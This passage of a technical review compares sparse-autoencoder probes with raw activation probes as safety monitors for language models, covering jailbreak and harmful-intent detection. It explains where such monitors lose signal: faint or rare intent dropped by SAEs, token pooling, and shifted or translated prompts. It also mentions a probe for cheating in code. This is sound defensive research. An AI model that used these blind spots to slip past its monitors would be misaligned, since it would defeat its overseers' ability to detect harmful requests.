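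With 450 labelled prompts, as in Tsatsos's study, and 3,584 coordinates, a raw probe has more weights than examples, so it could usually fit the training prompts perfectly even if the labels were random. An SAE probe can be much smaller. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) rank features by how much their average activation differs between the two classes and keep the top 16 or 128. They expected this to help with scarce, unbalanced or noisy labels, because a few features that match the concept should be easier to learn from than thousands of arbitrary coordinates. They also acknowledge that even the model's true concepts might give only a mild advantage.

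Choosing the features also requires labels. Suppose a developer has 20 labelled prompts, ten of them harmful, and the dictionary contains 1,000 irrelevant features that are each active on five of the 20. Each of these features has a 252/15,504 chance, or about 1.6%, of being active only on harmful prompts. About 16 would do so by chance, so a 16-feature probe could consist entirely of irrelevant features. When labels are few, sparse features therefore help only if the relevant ones stand out clearly from a very large number of candidates.

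### What the SAE fails to rebuild

An SAE's training objective determines which information the SAE loses. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared reconstruction error allocates capacity by distance in activation space. If the topic of a text moves the activation by 10 units and harmful intent moves it by 0.5, leaving out the topic adds 100 to the squared error and leaving out the intent adds 0.25. If harmful intent is present on only one token in 1,000, leaving it out adds an average of only 0.00025 per token. Training therefore puts little pressure on an SAE with a limited number of active features to use one for harmful intent.

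*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of them explained about 67% of the variance, normally a reasonably good reconstruction, but recovered almost none of the true features. BatchTopK, one of these three, recovered only three features. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 99.9%. In a further test, TopK recovered only 43% and the others 7% to 9%. The paper attributes such failures to a bias towards the most frequent features. Requests for help with a weapon are rare in ordinary text, so this bias could reduce a safety monitor's accuracy.

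The loss also appears outside language models. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026), a visual anomaly detector averaged an AUROC of 0.872 across 40 categories with the original activations and 0.837 with the SAE's reconstructions. The detector isn't a linear probe, but the comparison isolates the effect of leaving out the reconstruction error.

### Splitting a raw probe's score

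For a linear probe, we can calculate exactly how much of a score the SAE misses. Let e be the reconstruction error and d_i the decoder direction of feature i, which is one column of W_dec. The activation is then

h = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i + e

Putting this into the raw probe's score gives

w·h + b = b + w·b_dec + Σ f_i(w·d_i) + w·e

The first two terms are the same for every input. Each active feature contributes its activation times w·d_i, which measures how far the feature's direction points along the probe's. The last term is the part of the score that no feature accounts for. The equation holds for any linear probe and any SAE with a linear decoder, however badly the SAE reconstructs the model's activation.

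Here is an invented warning with three active features:

| Part of the score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's offset, b | | −1.0 |
| SAE's offset, w·b_dec | | 0.1 |
| "passwords and authentication" | 3 × 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "command-line instructions" | 2 × 0.15 | 0.3 |
| "polite requests" | 4 × (−0.05) | −0.2 |
| Reconstruction error, w·e | | 2.2 |
| Total | | 2.0 |

The total of 2.0 gives a probability of 0.88, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the monitor raises a warning. Without the reconstruction error, the score would be −0.2 and the probability 0.45, so the monitor would not raise a warning. The three features together add 0.7 to the score and the error adds 2.2, about three times as much. The error can also dominate in real probes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found 74% of the score margin in the error for a probe that detects cheating in code.

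A good overall reconstruction doesn't rule this out. If h has length 100 and e has length 10, the error makes up only 1% of the activation's squared length. But if the probe's weight vector w has length 0.5 and points in the same direction as e, the error contributes 5 points to the probe's score.

The split matters for the observability claim because it lets an operator choose the classifier and the explanation separately. The operator can use the raw probe to decide when to raise a warning, keep its accuracy, and still see how much each feature contributed to the score and how much remains unexplained. In the example, showing only the three labels would suggest to an operator that the warning is mainly about passwords, even though most of the score is unexplained.

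The split has limits as an explanation. A different SAE would divide the same score differently, and the contributions of two features with similar directions can depend on which of them the encoder happens to activate. The feature labels can also be wrong, as they can with an SAE probe. But the split is an alternative to the SAE probes Tatsat and Shater argue for, since it gives an operator feature labels without requiring an SAE classifier.

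An SAE probe can also weight features more freely than a raw probe can. In the equation, a linear probe on the reconstruction must give feature i the weight w·d_i, so two features with nearly the same direction get nearly the same weight. An SAE probe can give each feature any weight. It can therefore match any linear probe on the reconstruction and may do better, but it cannot use e.

In preliminary work at Anthropic on prompts about bioweapons, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, 2024) trained a classifier on the autoencoder's reconstruction error alone and gave its predicted probability to their probe as an extra feature. This closed the gap where the features had done worse than raw activations. Every input to the resulting monitor is readable except that probability, which an operator could treat as the unexplained part.

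### Memorised documents in the reconstruction error

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compares detectors trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation with detectors trained on the reconstruction error. The detectors are used for membership inference, which means finding out whether a model saw a particular document during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model.

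In controlled experiments with Pythia, a family of open language models, detectors performed worse on the reconstruction than on the full activation, and they recovered much of the lost signal from the error. Detectors also performed better on the error than on the reconstruction across ten combinations of model and SAE, covering six architecture families. The experimenters checked whether the detectors were merely picking up activation size, document length or the words in the documents, and also ran a test with shuffled labels. None of these checks explained the pattern.

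A probe can succeed on the SAE's error even if the features also carry the signal. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that the error alone classified their prompts about as well as the features or the raw activations did. They suspect this is due to shrinkage, in which the penalty on feature activity makes the SAE underestimate each feature and leave a little of it in the error. If a feature's true strength is 3 and the SAE records 2.7, the error contains 0.3 times the feature's direction, which a probe can scale up.

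Shrinkage could explain why the error does as well as the reconstruction, but it less easily explains why the error does better in setting after setting. The trace of a memorised document may be small and specific, and the SAE may have no feature for it. Or both the reconstruction and the error may contain the trace, but it is easier to find in the error because the SAE has removed most of the large variation in topic and style. In either case, an operator would lose accuracy by training a linear detector on the reconstruction.

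The result may not carry over fully to safety monitors. An SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for one document among many, whereas the themes of harmful requests recur across prompts. The detectors also ran on the SAE's reconstruction rather than its features, so a probe with freely chosen weights on the features might have detected more.

A larger dictionary may not solve the problem. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied the nonlinear part of the error, which no linear function of the activation can predict. They found that it contains fewer unlearned features than the linear part, and that SAEs trained on it do worse. A more thorough search for the right features at each token reduced the nonlinear error very slightly.

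### Averaging tokens before or after encoding

An SAE monitor can also lose a signal through the order in which it processes the tokens. Suppose a prompt has eight tokens and the SAE sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a threshold of 1. Before the threshold, the feature has the value 6 on one token and 0 on the other seven. The result depends on when the tokens are combined:

| Order | Value of the feature |
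|---|---|
| Average the activations, then encode | 0, because the average of 0.75 is below the threshold |
| Encode each token, then average | 0.75 |
| Encode each token, then take the maximum | 6 |

Tatsat and Shater averaged 32 tokens before encoding. If a feature's threshold were 1, a feature present on only one of those tokens would need a value above 32 there to survive the averaging. For their raw probes, averaging weakens a signal on one token but doesn't remove it, because the score of the average activation equals the average of the tokens' scores. Some of the SAE probes' disadvantage in that study may therefore come from the averaging rather than the features. Encoding the tokens before averaging would show how much.

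Averaging across tokens before applying the SAE can also activate a feature that was active on no token. Suppose an SAE keeps only the strongest feature. On the first token, feature A has the value 10, B has 0 and C has 6. On the second, A has 0, B has 10 and C has 6. The SAE would activate A on the first token and B on the second. In the average, A and B have 5 and C has 6, so it would activate C. An auditor who searched the conversation for what C describes would find no token on which the SAE had activated C.

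Taking the maximum causes trouble for raw probes instead. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues took the maximum of each coordinate over the whole prompt for their raw baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues consider this a weak baseline, because single coordinates are unlikely to have a meaning of their own. The maxima come from different tokens, and large negative values disappear. They propose attention pooling as a fairer alternative:

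score = Σ a_t(w·h_t)

The probe scores each token t separately and learns weights a_t that add up to 1, so it can give more weight to the tokens that matter. In experiments with maximum pooling, much of the SAE probes' apparent advantage disappeared when they were compared with this baseline.

### Predictions for held-out and shifted data

By these arguments, the raw probe should be more accurate on held-out data with plenty of labels whenever the label follows a roughly linear signal that the SAE reconstructs poorly. If the reconstruction error contains little of the signal, a probe that uses all the SAE's features should be at least as accurate as the raw probe. It could be more accurate if the label depends on a combination of concepts that no linear boundary in activation space separates, if labels are few and the relevant features stand out, or if the signal appears on a single token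 and the SAE encodes each token before pooling.

An SAE could make a probe more or less accurate on data unlike its training prompts. If a feature represents a concept such as "password theft", the probe's weight on it should remain valid when the wording or the language changes, while a probe on raw activations may have relied on details of the training prompts. But the SAE also learned from a limited sample of text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs need more active features and often have a larger reconstruction error. An SAE probe may therefore have less of the activation to work with on those inputs.

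Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied new combinations of familiar concepts. The training data contain concept 1 together with 2, and 2 together with 3, while the test data contain 1 together with 3. A linear probe that is perfect on the training combinations can fail on the new one, and SAEs failed too. An algorithm that searched for the best features separately for each activation succeeded almost perfectly with the true feature directions, but not with the directions the SAE had learned. The SAE therefore failed mainly because of its dictionary, the set of directions it had learned.

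This suggests that better dictionaries could change the comparison. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the same kind of search with a separately learned dictionary beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets they tried with activations from Gemma-2-2B. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, this was the only label-free method of finding features that beat raw activations. The type of SAE matters too. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that each encoder builds in its own assumptions about the shape of concepts.

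A developer can't work out from theory how large these effects are for a given model and label, but could measure them by training linear probes on the same examples in three forms: the full activation, the SAE's reconstruction and the SAE's features. The difference in accuracy between the first two probes would measure what the SAE loses, and the difference between the last two would measure what the probe gains from weighting the features freely.

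## Comparisons on test data like the training data

Kantamneni and colleagues tested these predictions on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. Some of the tasks are easy, such as deciding whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others are hard even for people, such as deciding whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. The researchers ran most of the experiments on Gemma-2-9B with SAEs from Gemma Scope, and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs from a similar collection, Llama Scope. On Gemma, the probes used the activation of each prompt's last token at layer 20, where raw probes did best. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or a million.

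### What SAE probes add to a developer's options

If researchers train probes on dozens of SAEs and report only the best test score, that score is partly luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a developer who has to choose a classifier before seeing the test data. The developer trains five kinds of classifier on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The developer then picks the one with the highest AUROC on separate validation examples and scores it on the test set. The researchers repeated this procedure with SAE probes among the candidates, and used the change in test AUROC to measure how much SAE probes would help the developer.

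Giving a developer more probes to choose from can lower test performance, because a worse probe may score best on the validation data by chance. Suppose the raw probe's true AUROC is 0.92 and the SAE probe's is 0.90, but the SAE probe happens to score 0.93 on the validation examples. The developer picks it and loses 0.02 in AUROC. Something like this seems to have happened under ordinary conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples. An SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly.

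Ordinary conditions give SAE features little chance to help, so Kantamneni and colleagues also made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 19 class ratios, from 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped training labels, from 0 to 50% | No average gain |
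| Covariate shift | Altered test prompts for 8 datasets | Often worse than raw logistic regression |

The validation step picked SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets in some of these conditions, so the probes had many chances to help. Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation examples no longer resemble the test examples, so choosing by validation score makes little sense. For those two conditions, the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations.

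The same researchers' preliminary results had looked better for SAEs. On about 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the raw baselines in 27% of cases, and in 35% of cases with fewer than 34 training examples. These results conflict with the later ones less than they seem to, because with very few examples the SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses. A developer who can't tell in advance whether an SAE probe will do better on their task gains nothing on average by using one.

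The covariate-shift tests show one way features fail. For three datasets, the researchers translated the test prompts into another language. One feature was labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, with no indication that it depended on the language. It had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English prompts and 0.64 on the French ones. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French.

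They also checked whether the SAE probes had relied on irrelevant features. A language model ranked eight features per task by the relevance of their labels, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while a third task seemed to need all eight features. The gains were much smaller than the loss from the shift, so the relevant features themselves seem to have generalised poorly.

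### Pooling, newer SAEs and the choice of layer

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's maximum over the whole prompt and the raw probes still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the raw probes could also use attention pooling. The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets for these tests, but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If those are the counts, the direction of each change is more reliable than its size.

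Pooling may also explain a contrary result. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAE features reached a macro-F1 above 0.8 on safety-related classification and beat both the model's hidden states and a word-counting baseline. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, these SAE probes combined many tokens and used the whole dictionary, while the probes on hidden states used a single token. Gallifant and colleagues also reduced each feature to on or off, but Kantamneni and colleagues tried that step and found no significant benefit.

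Some of the choices that made SAE probes more accurate also made them harder to inspect. Probes did better with SAEs that activate more features per token, and better with 128 features than with 16. Dictionary size mattered little. An operator who wants a short list of reasons beside each warning therefore gives up some accuracy compared with the best SAE probes, on top of any loss compared with raw probes.

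Newer SAE designs had not clearly improved results by early 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma-2-2B and found a slight upward trend in performance that was not statistically significant.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected to the fixed layer. The model might represent a concept with a few clear features at one layer and spread it over many at another. A raw probe at the wrong layer can still combine thousands of weakly relevant coordinates, but a probe with 16 features can't. Choosing the layer where raw probes do best therefore favours them, and a fairer test would let each method use its best layer. Another reader agreed in principle but didn't expect it to make a big difference. Tatsat and Shater's results give that view some support, because their SAE probes used features from four or six layers and still did worse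 on held-out steps.

The same reader doubted that even a perfect SAE would beat a raw probe in this kind of comparison, because the probe needs only one direction for its label and can learn it from examples. On this view, the study provides little evidence about using SAEs to discover concepts nobody has thought to label. It is still relevant to monitoring, because a monitor's developer usually knows what it should detect.

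### Labelling topics token by token

*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) uses SAE features for a different kind of monitor. Its system, TopicScope, assigns every token one of seven business topics, such as legal, financial or healthcare. A company could use it to notice when its billing assistant starts giving tax advice.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote 10,000 short exchanges and marked which passage belonged to which topic. Mallagundla and Patel ran these texts through Gemma 3 1B and 4B and recorded the activations of the last ten layers. They trained three kinds of small detector: a recurrent network (GRU), a convolutional network (ConvNeXt) and a transformer. Unlike a linear probe, these can use earlier tokens when they label the current one.

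The SAEs have 16,384 features per layer, of which the detectors mostly used 150. Mallagundla and Patel tried four ways of choosing them. Summation takes the features with the most total activity. The F-statistic takes those whose averages differ most between topics, relative to their spread within a topic. Group lasso fits a linear probe with a penalty that removes whole features. The dynamic method takes the 150 strongest features of each token, so the selection changes from token to token. For comparison, they also trained the detectors on the raw activations. The table gives the macro-F1 on 1,500 held-out exchanges, in percent:

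| Model and detector | Raw | Summation | F-statistic | Group lasso | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, GRU | 96.5 | 94.5 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.1 |
| 1B, ConvNeXt | 96.7 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| 1B, transformer | 95.9 | 94.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| 4B, GRU | 96.3 | 87.4 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 92.4 |
| 4B, ConvNeXt | 97.5 | 92.4 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| 4B, transformer | 94.9 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.0 |

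The raw detectors did at least as well as the SAE detectors in 20 of the 24 comparisons and never trailed by more than 0.6 points. Each detector had only one training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The method of choosing features often mattered more than the SAE itself. For the GRU on the 4B model, switching from summation to the F-statistic raised the score by nine points.

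The near-tie fits the theory, since a text's topic is one of the easier things for an SAE to preserve. Equal accuracy on topic doesn't imply equal accuracy on a faint or rare signal such as harmful intent.

### Where the smaller detector comes from

Mallagundla and Patel conclude that the SAE isn't needed for accuracy but keeps the detector small. On the 4B model, the detectors that use 150 preselected SAE features per layer have 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, while those that use raw coordinates have 7.6 to 20.7 million. But they reduced the number of SAE features and not the number of raw coordinates, so the comparison can't show that the SAE is responsible for the difference in size.

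The detectors differ only in their first step, which maps the inputs to an internal width of 256. Ten layers of raw activations give 10 × 2,560 = 25,600 inputs, while ten layers of 150 features give 1,500. For the transformer, the extra inputs need

(25,600 − 1,500) × 256 ≈ 6.2 million parameters

which is the whole difference between 7.6 and 1.4 million. A developer could get the same saving by keeping 150 raw coordinates per layer, or by compressing each layer to 150 principal components. Either detector would have 1,500 inputs and the same size as the SAE version. It might be less accurate, but the study doesn't include this comparison. With the dynamic method, the detectors have about 54,000 inputs and 14.9 to 42.5 million parameters, which makes them larger than the raw ones. The saving therefore depends on discarding nearly all the features in advance.

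The SAE also has to compute the 1,500 features. Mallagundla and Patel load only the parts of the encoder needed for this, which take another 1.73 million parameters on the 1B model and 3.84 million on the 4B model. Adding these gives a smaller saving:

| Gemma 3 4B, millions of parameters | SAE detector alone | With the encoder | Raw detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 2.1 | 5.9 | 20.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.7 |
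| Transformer | 1.4 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

The encoder also grows with the width of the language model, so the whole monitor does too, even though the detector's size is fixed. The difference in size would hardly matter to most operators, since even the largest raw detector has about 0.5% as many parameters as the 4B model it monitors.

The detectors also worked on text that Gemma wrote. Mallagundla and Patel had no token labels for these responses, so they measured the share of tokens that the detectors assigned to a topic the user had requested. With label-based selection, the SAE detectors reached 90% to 98%. The raw detectors reached about 95% in five of six cases, but the transformer on the 4B model reached only 88%, compared with 96% using F-statistic features. The raw detectors had the highest value in five of six cases on a second measure, the share of responses in which every requested topic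 received at least a tenth of the tokens. Neither measure is a true accuracy score, because Gemma may have ignored a requested topic or written about a different one.

Mallagundla and Patel also mention that an operator can inspect every input of an SAE detector by name. This is less informative than it is for a linear SAE probe, because their detectors combine features across many tokens in nonlinear ways. The score therefore isn't a sum in which each feature has a fixed weight. An operator can see from the names which features the detector can use, but needs another method to estimate which ones it used for a given token.

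### Detecting jailbreaks

Rahman (2026), in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, reports a much larger disadvantage for SAE features. His benchmark, SAEGuardBench, compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models:

| Model | AUROC, raw probe | AUROC, SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
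| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Rahman found that the gap persisted at other layers, with larger dictionaries and with nonlinear classifiers. He attributes the gap to the SAE's training objective, which gives little weight to directions with little variance. In his analysis of the directions relevant to safety, one component accounted for 13% of the variance in the SAE's reconstruction and 58% of the variance in the reconstruction error.

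The explanation is plausible, but the size of the gap is a reason for caution. An AUROC of 0.477 on Llama-3.1-8B is slightly worse than guessing. The SAE may have lost the whole signal, but a technical mistake, such as activations on the wrong scale or an SAE from a different layer, would produce the same result. The perfect score on the 70B model may reflect an obvious difference between the jailbreak and harmless prompts, such as length or format. SAEGuardBench is a single author's preprint, and its project page gives no margins of error. Its results match the other comparisons on which probe does better, but they are weak evidence for the size of the difference.

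Rahman also trained classifiers on raw activations and SAE features together. These hybrids reached between 88% and 106% of the raw probe's performance, depending on the model. A hybrid could in principle always match the raw probe by not using the features, so the 88% suggests that the thousands of additional inputs caused overfitting. The 106% suggests that the features helped on at least one model. If the percentages are ratios of AUROCs, that model must be Gemma-3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, because a 6% gain on either of the others would give an AUROC above 1.

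For practical use, Rahman proposes InterpGuard, in which a raw probe decides whether to flag a prompt and the SAE provides the labels of the most active features for flagged prompts only. The raw probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets, and 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related feature among their ten most active. The project page has no matching figure for harmless prompts. If most of those also have such a feature, an operator learns very little from seeing one beside a warning. The most active features also may not be the ones that raised the raw probe's score. Splitting the score into contributions from each feature and from the SAE's reconstruction error would be a better way to find those.

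### Detectors chosen by a feature's label

A developer with no labelled examples could choose an SAE feature by its label, but *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such features are poor detectors too. This benchmark tests methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering a model towards them. On Gemma-2-2B and 9B, difference-in-means was among the best detection methods, while the SAEs were not competitive at either detection or steering. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it, and scores a new text by how far its activation points in the resulting direction.

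Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept from weak labels. It was competitive at both tasks. They published collections of ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means directions as large as an SAE's dictionary. Each direction is built for a named concept, so an operator can have a large set of named directions without training an SAE.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* was unfair to SAEs because it relied on Neuronpedia's feature labels. They instead matched features to the tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They treated a feature as predicting a tag when the share of a post's tokens on which it was active exceeded a threshold. They kept the feature-tag pairs with the best F1 scores, after adjusting for how common each tag was and removing features with little effect on the model's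 output. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting the model.

Their rebuttal concerns steering and doesn't compare the features with raw probes as detectors. It suggests that wrong or vague feature labels cause part of the problem, and that suitable features may exist under other names. But finding them required labelled posts, which a developer could use to train a raw probe instead.

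### Output confidence and comparisons between models

A raw probe can also look impressive because it recovers information the operator could get more easily. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the highest of these is a simple measure of its confidence. If the model tends to be less confident when it makes mistakes, a probe can predict mistakes by estimating confidence from the activations.

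In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how much of a probe's success the model's confidence explains, using 13 models from six families. He trained linear probes to predict each token's loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. To remove the effect of confidence, he ranked the tokens by probe score, loss, confidence and the length of the activation vector. He then subtracted from the probe-score and loss rankings whatever the other two could predict, and correlated the remainders. He uses "observability" to mean how much a linear probe can predict after these controls, which is narrower than an operator's ability to see what a warning is based on.

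On the smallest GPT-2 model, the controls reduced the correlation from 0.549 to 0.282. Across the 13 models, they removed an average of 57.7% of the raw signal. They removed 21.1% on Gemma 3 1B and between 48.6% and 75.8% on the other twelve.

The average doesn't carry over directly to monitors for jailbreaks or topics. Loss is defined by the probability of the next token, so we should expect it to be strongly linked to confidence. But a prompt can be harmful whether or not the model is sure of its next word. The risk is greater for Tatsat and Shater's Tool-Need probe, because the model's probability of starting a tool call may contain much of the same information. Comparing the probe with that probability would show what the activations add.

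The raw probe still outperformed the SAE probe with these controls in a test of one SAE on the smallest GPT-2 model. With confidence and activation length removed, the raw probe reached 0.290 and an SAE probe with 24,576 features reached 0.255. The raw probe's advantage in this test therefore did not come only from better access to the model's confidence.

The spread between models makes it harder to compare backbones. Suppose raw probes reach a correlation of 0.50 on two models, and the controls remove 48.6% of it on one and 75.8% on the other. The first probe retains a correlation of 0.26 and the second 0.12, even though their raw scores were equal. A developer testing whether a monitor works across backbones should therefore report a confidence-only baseline for each, as well as the probe's score.

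After the controls, Carmichael found large differences between models of similar size. The correlation was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 3B but 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.313 for Mistral 7B but 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B. Nonlinear probes and other layers didn't raise Llama 3.2 3B to the level of the stronger models. In Pythia, whose models share their training data and general recipe, three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had correlations of about 0.10, while six other configurations had between 0.21 and 0.38. Carmichael attributes the difference to the configuration. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few designs, and the effect of 24 layers can't be separated from that of 16 heads in this suite.

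In one of the weak Pythia models, the signal was present early in training but faded later, even as the model became better at predicting text. If signals of harm fade in the same way, a monitor that works on one language model could fail on the next for reasons unrelated to the monitor's design, and an SAE couldn't restore the lost signal.

The amount of training data can also distort such comparisons. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose activations have 896 coordinates, the controlled correlation stayed near the detection limit with fewer than 450 example tokens per coordinate. It reached its normal level only above 600 per coordinate, or about 540,000 tokens in total. Repeated runs with too little data agreed closely, so the small margin of error did not reveal the shortage. A developer who trains probes on the same few thousand examples for every model may therefore put wider models at a disadvantage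 and mistake a shortage of data for a weakness of the model.

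## Comparisons on data unlike the training data

A monitor in use meets prompts that its developers never collected, so it also has to work on unfamiliar data. Researchers had a specific reason to hope that SAE probes would do better there, even if they did slightly worse on familiar data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained it in a post of March 2025, which divides the patterns a probe can learn into three kinds:

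- Noise appears only in the training examples and doesn't help on held-out ones.
- Spurious correlations also hold in the held-out examples, but not in data from elsewhere.
- True signal holds everywhere.

A probe stops fitting noise when it has enough training examples, but more examples from the same source don't remove a spurious correlation. If all the harmful training prompts are instructions and many harmless ones are questions, a probe that detects question marks will do well on held-out prompts from the same source but miss harmful questions elsewhere. A raw probe can give a little weight to thousands of such cues. Researchers hoped that a probe limited to a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, would be less able to use them.

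### Harmful requests in unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B IT, which is trained to follow instructions. They trained probes to detect harmful user intent, whether or not the model refused. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench with harmless ones from the instruction dataset Alpaca. The researchers hid some harmful requests in jailbreaks and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the request's words.

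The shifted test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals. The raw probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones.

An SAE probe with a single feature couldn't fit the training prompts. SAE probes with about 20 features fitted them and did well on held-out prompts, but lost more accuracy than the raw probe on the shifted ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

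The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation. The table shows how much performance these probes lost compared with raw probes:

| SAE | Training prompts | Held-out prompts | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

If these losses are in AUROC, like the team's other results, the Gemma Scope probe had an AUROC of about 0.95 on shifted prompts. A harmful prompt would then score below a harmless one in about 1 in 20 pairs, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the raw probe. A held-out test would have shown almost none of this gap. The training prompts may have contained several cues to harm, enough of which survived in the SAE features for the probe to work. Some of those cues may have been missing from the shifted prompts, so that the probe needed information the SAE had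 lost.

Smith and colleagues suggest three further explanations: harmful intent may depend on many concepts instead of a few, the SAE may have learned those concepts poorly, or it may represent spurious cues as clearly as real ones. They had direct evidence for the last explanation. In an early version of their data, only Alpaca contained questions, so a feature that detected question marks was among the best at separating the data, even though it was easy to read and not a good sign of harm.

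They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, so the raw probe's excellent transfer partly depended on what they had learned from the SAE. They think they could have found the differences without an SAE, given more time.

The raw probe scored 0.999, which left SAE features almost no room to do better, so we can infer little from this result about harder shifts. It does, however, weaken a theoretical argument for better sparse methods. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that linear probes should also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. A known kind of harmful request in a new jailbreak looks like such a combination, yet the linear probe lost hardly any accuracy.

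### What a sparse probe can test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to treating the result as evidence about SAEs in particular. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with a readable feature for everything in an activation, might not produce sparse probes that transfer better. He thinks the experiment tested the more general idea that classifiers transfer better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and he considers the arguments for that idea fairly weak.

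A co-author of the post replied that a complete and crisp set of concepts should have done better. People want to detect harmful intent, so a tool that doesn't isolate it has a practical weakness, whether the SAE is at fault or the model has no such concept. The co-author would have accepted a small gap. The team gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of failures in other tasks and known defects, such as missing features.

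Marks is right about the sparse probes. Even if an SAE had a separate, crisp feature for every one of 200 kinds of harm, a probe with only 20 features would miss many harmful requests. But the probe on the reconstruction does test completeness, and its loss on shifted prompts shows that these SAEs left out something useful.

Marks proposed a test he would consider fair, in which people read the features and decide which ones the probe may use. He and his colleagues had used this method to remove information about gender from a classifier of biographies. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, which makes the success less impressive. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar method, letting a language model rank features by relevance, but the gains were smaller than the loss from the shift. These experiments test the observability claim more directly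 than ordinary SAE probes do, because they use the features' meanings to improve the monitor.

Another reader pointed out that benchmark labels reflect people's definition of "harmful intent", while an SAE may learn a slightly different concept that the model uses. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

### Pooled features and prompted probes on GPT-4o

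SAE probes did better in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a study from OpenAI. Tillman and Mossing used activations from GPT-4o and trained an SAE with about 512,000 features on 136 billion tokens of general text, then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews.

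The SAE probe took each feature's maximum over the whole passage and used about 1,000 features. The raw probe used only the last token. On test data from the same source, the SAE probe did better on every task except sentiment, where it did worse with few labels. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token of a review already summarises its sentiment, so the other tokens mostly add noise. A variant that used the SAE's values at the last token, before the step that sets most of them to zero, came close to the raw probe.

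They also tested "prompted probing", which needs no SAE. The operator adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trains a raw probe on the last token of the extended prompt. The model has to gather the relevant information at that token to answer the question. This method needed the fewest labels and did about as well as the SAE probe when labels were plentiful. Combining the two methods added little, perhaps because both collect the same scattered evidence.

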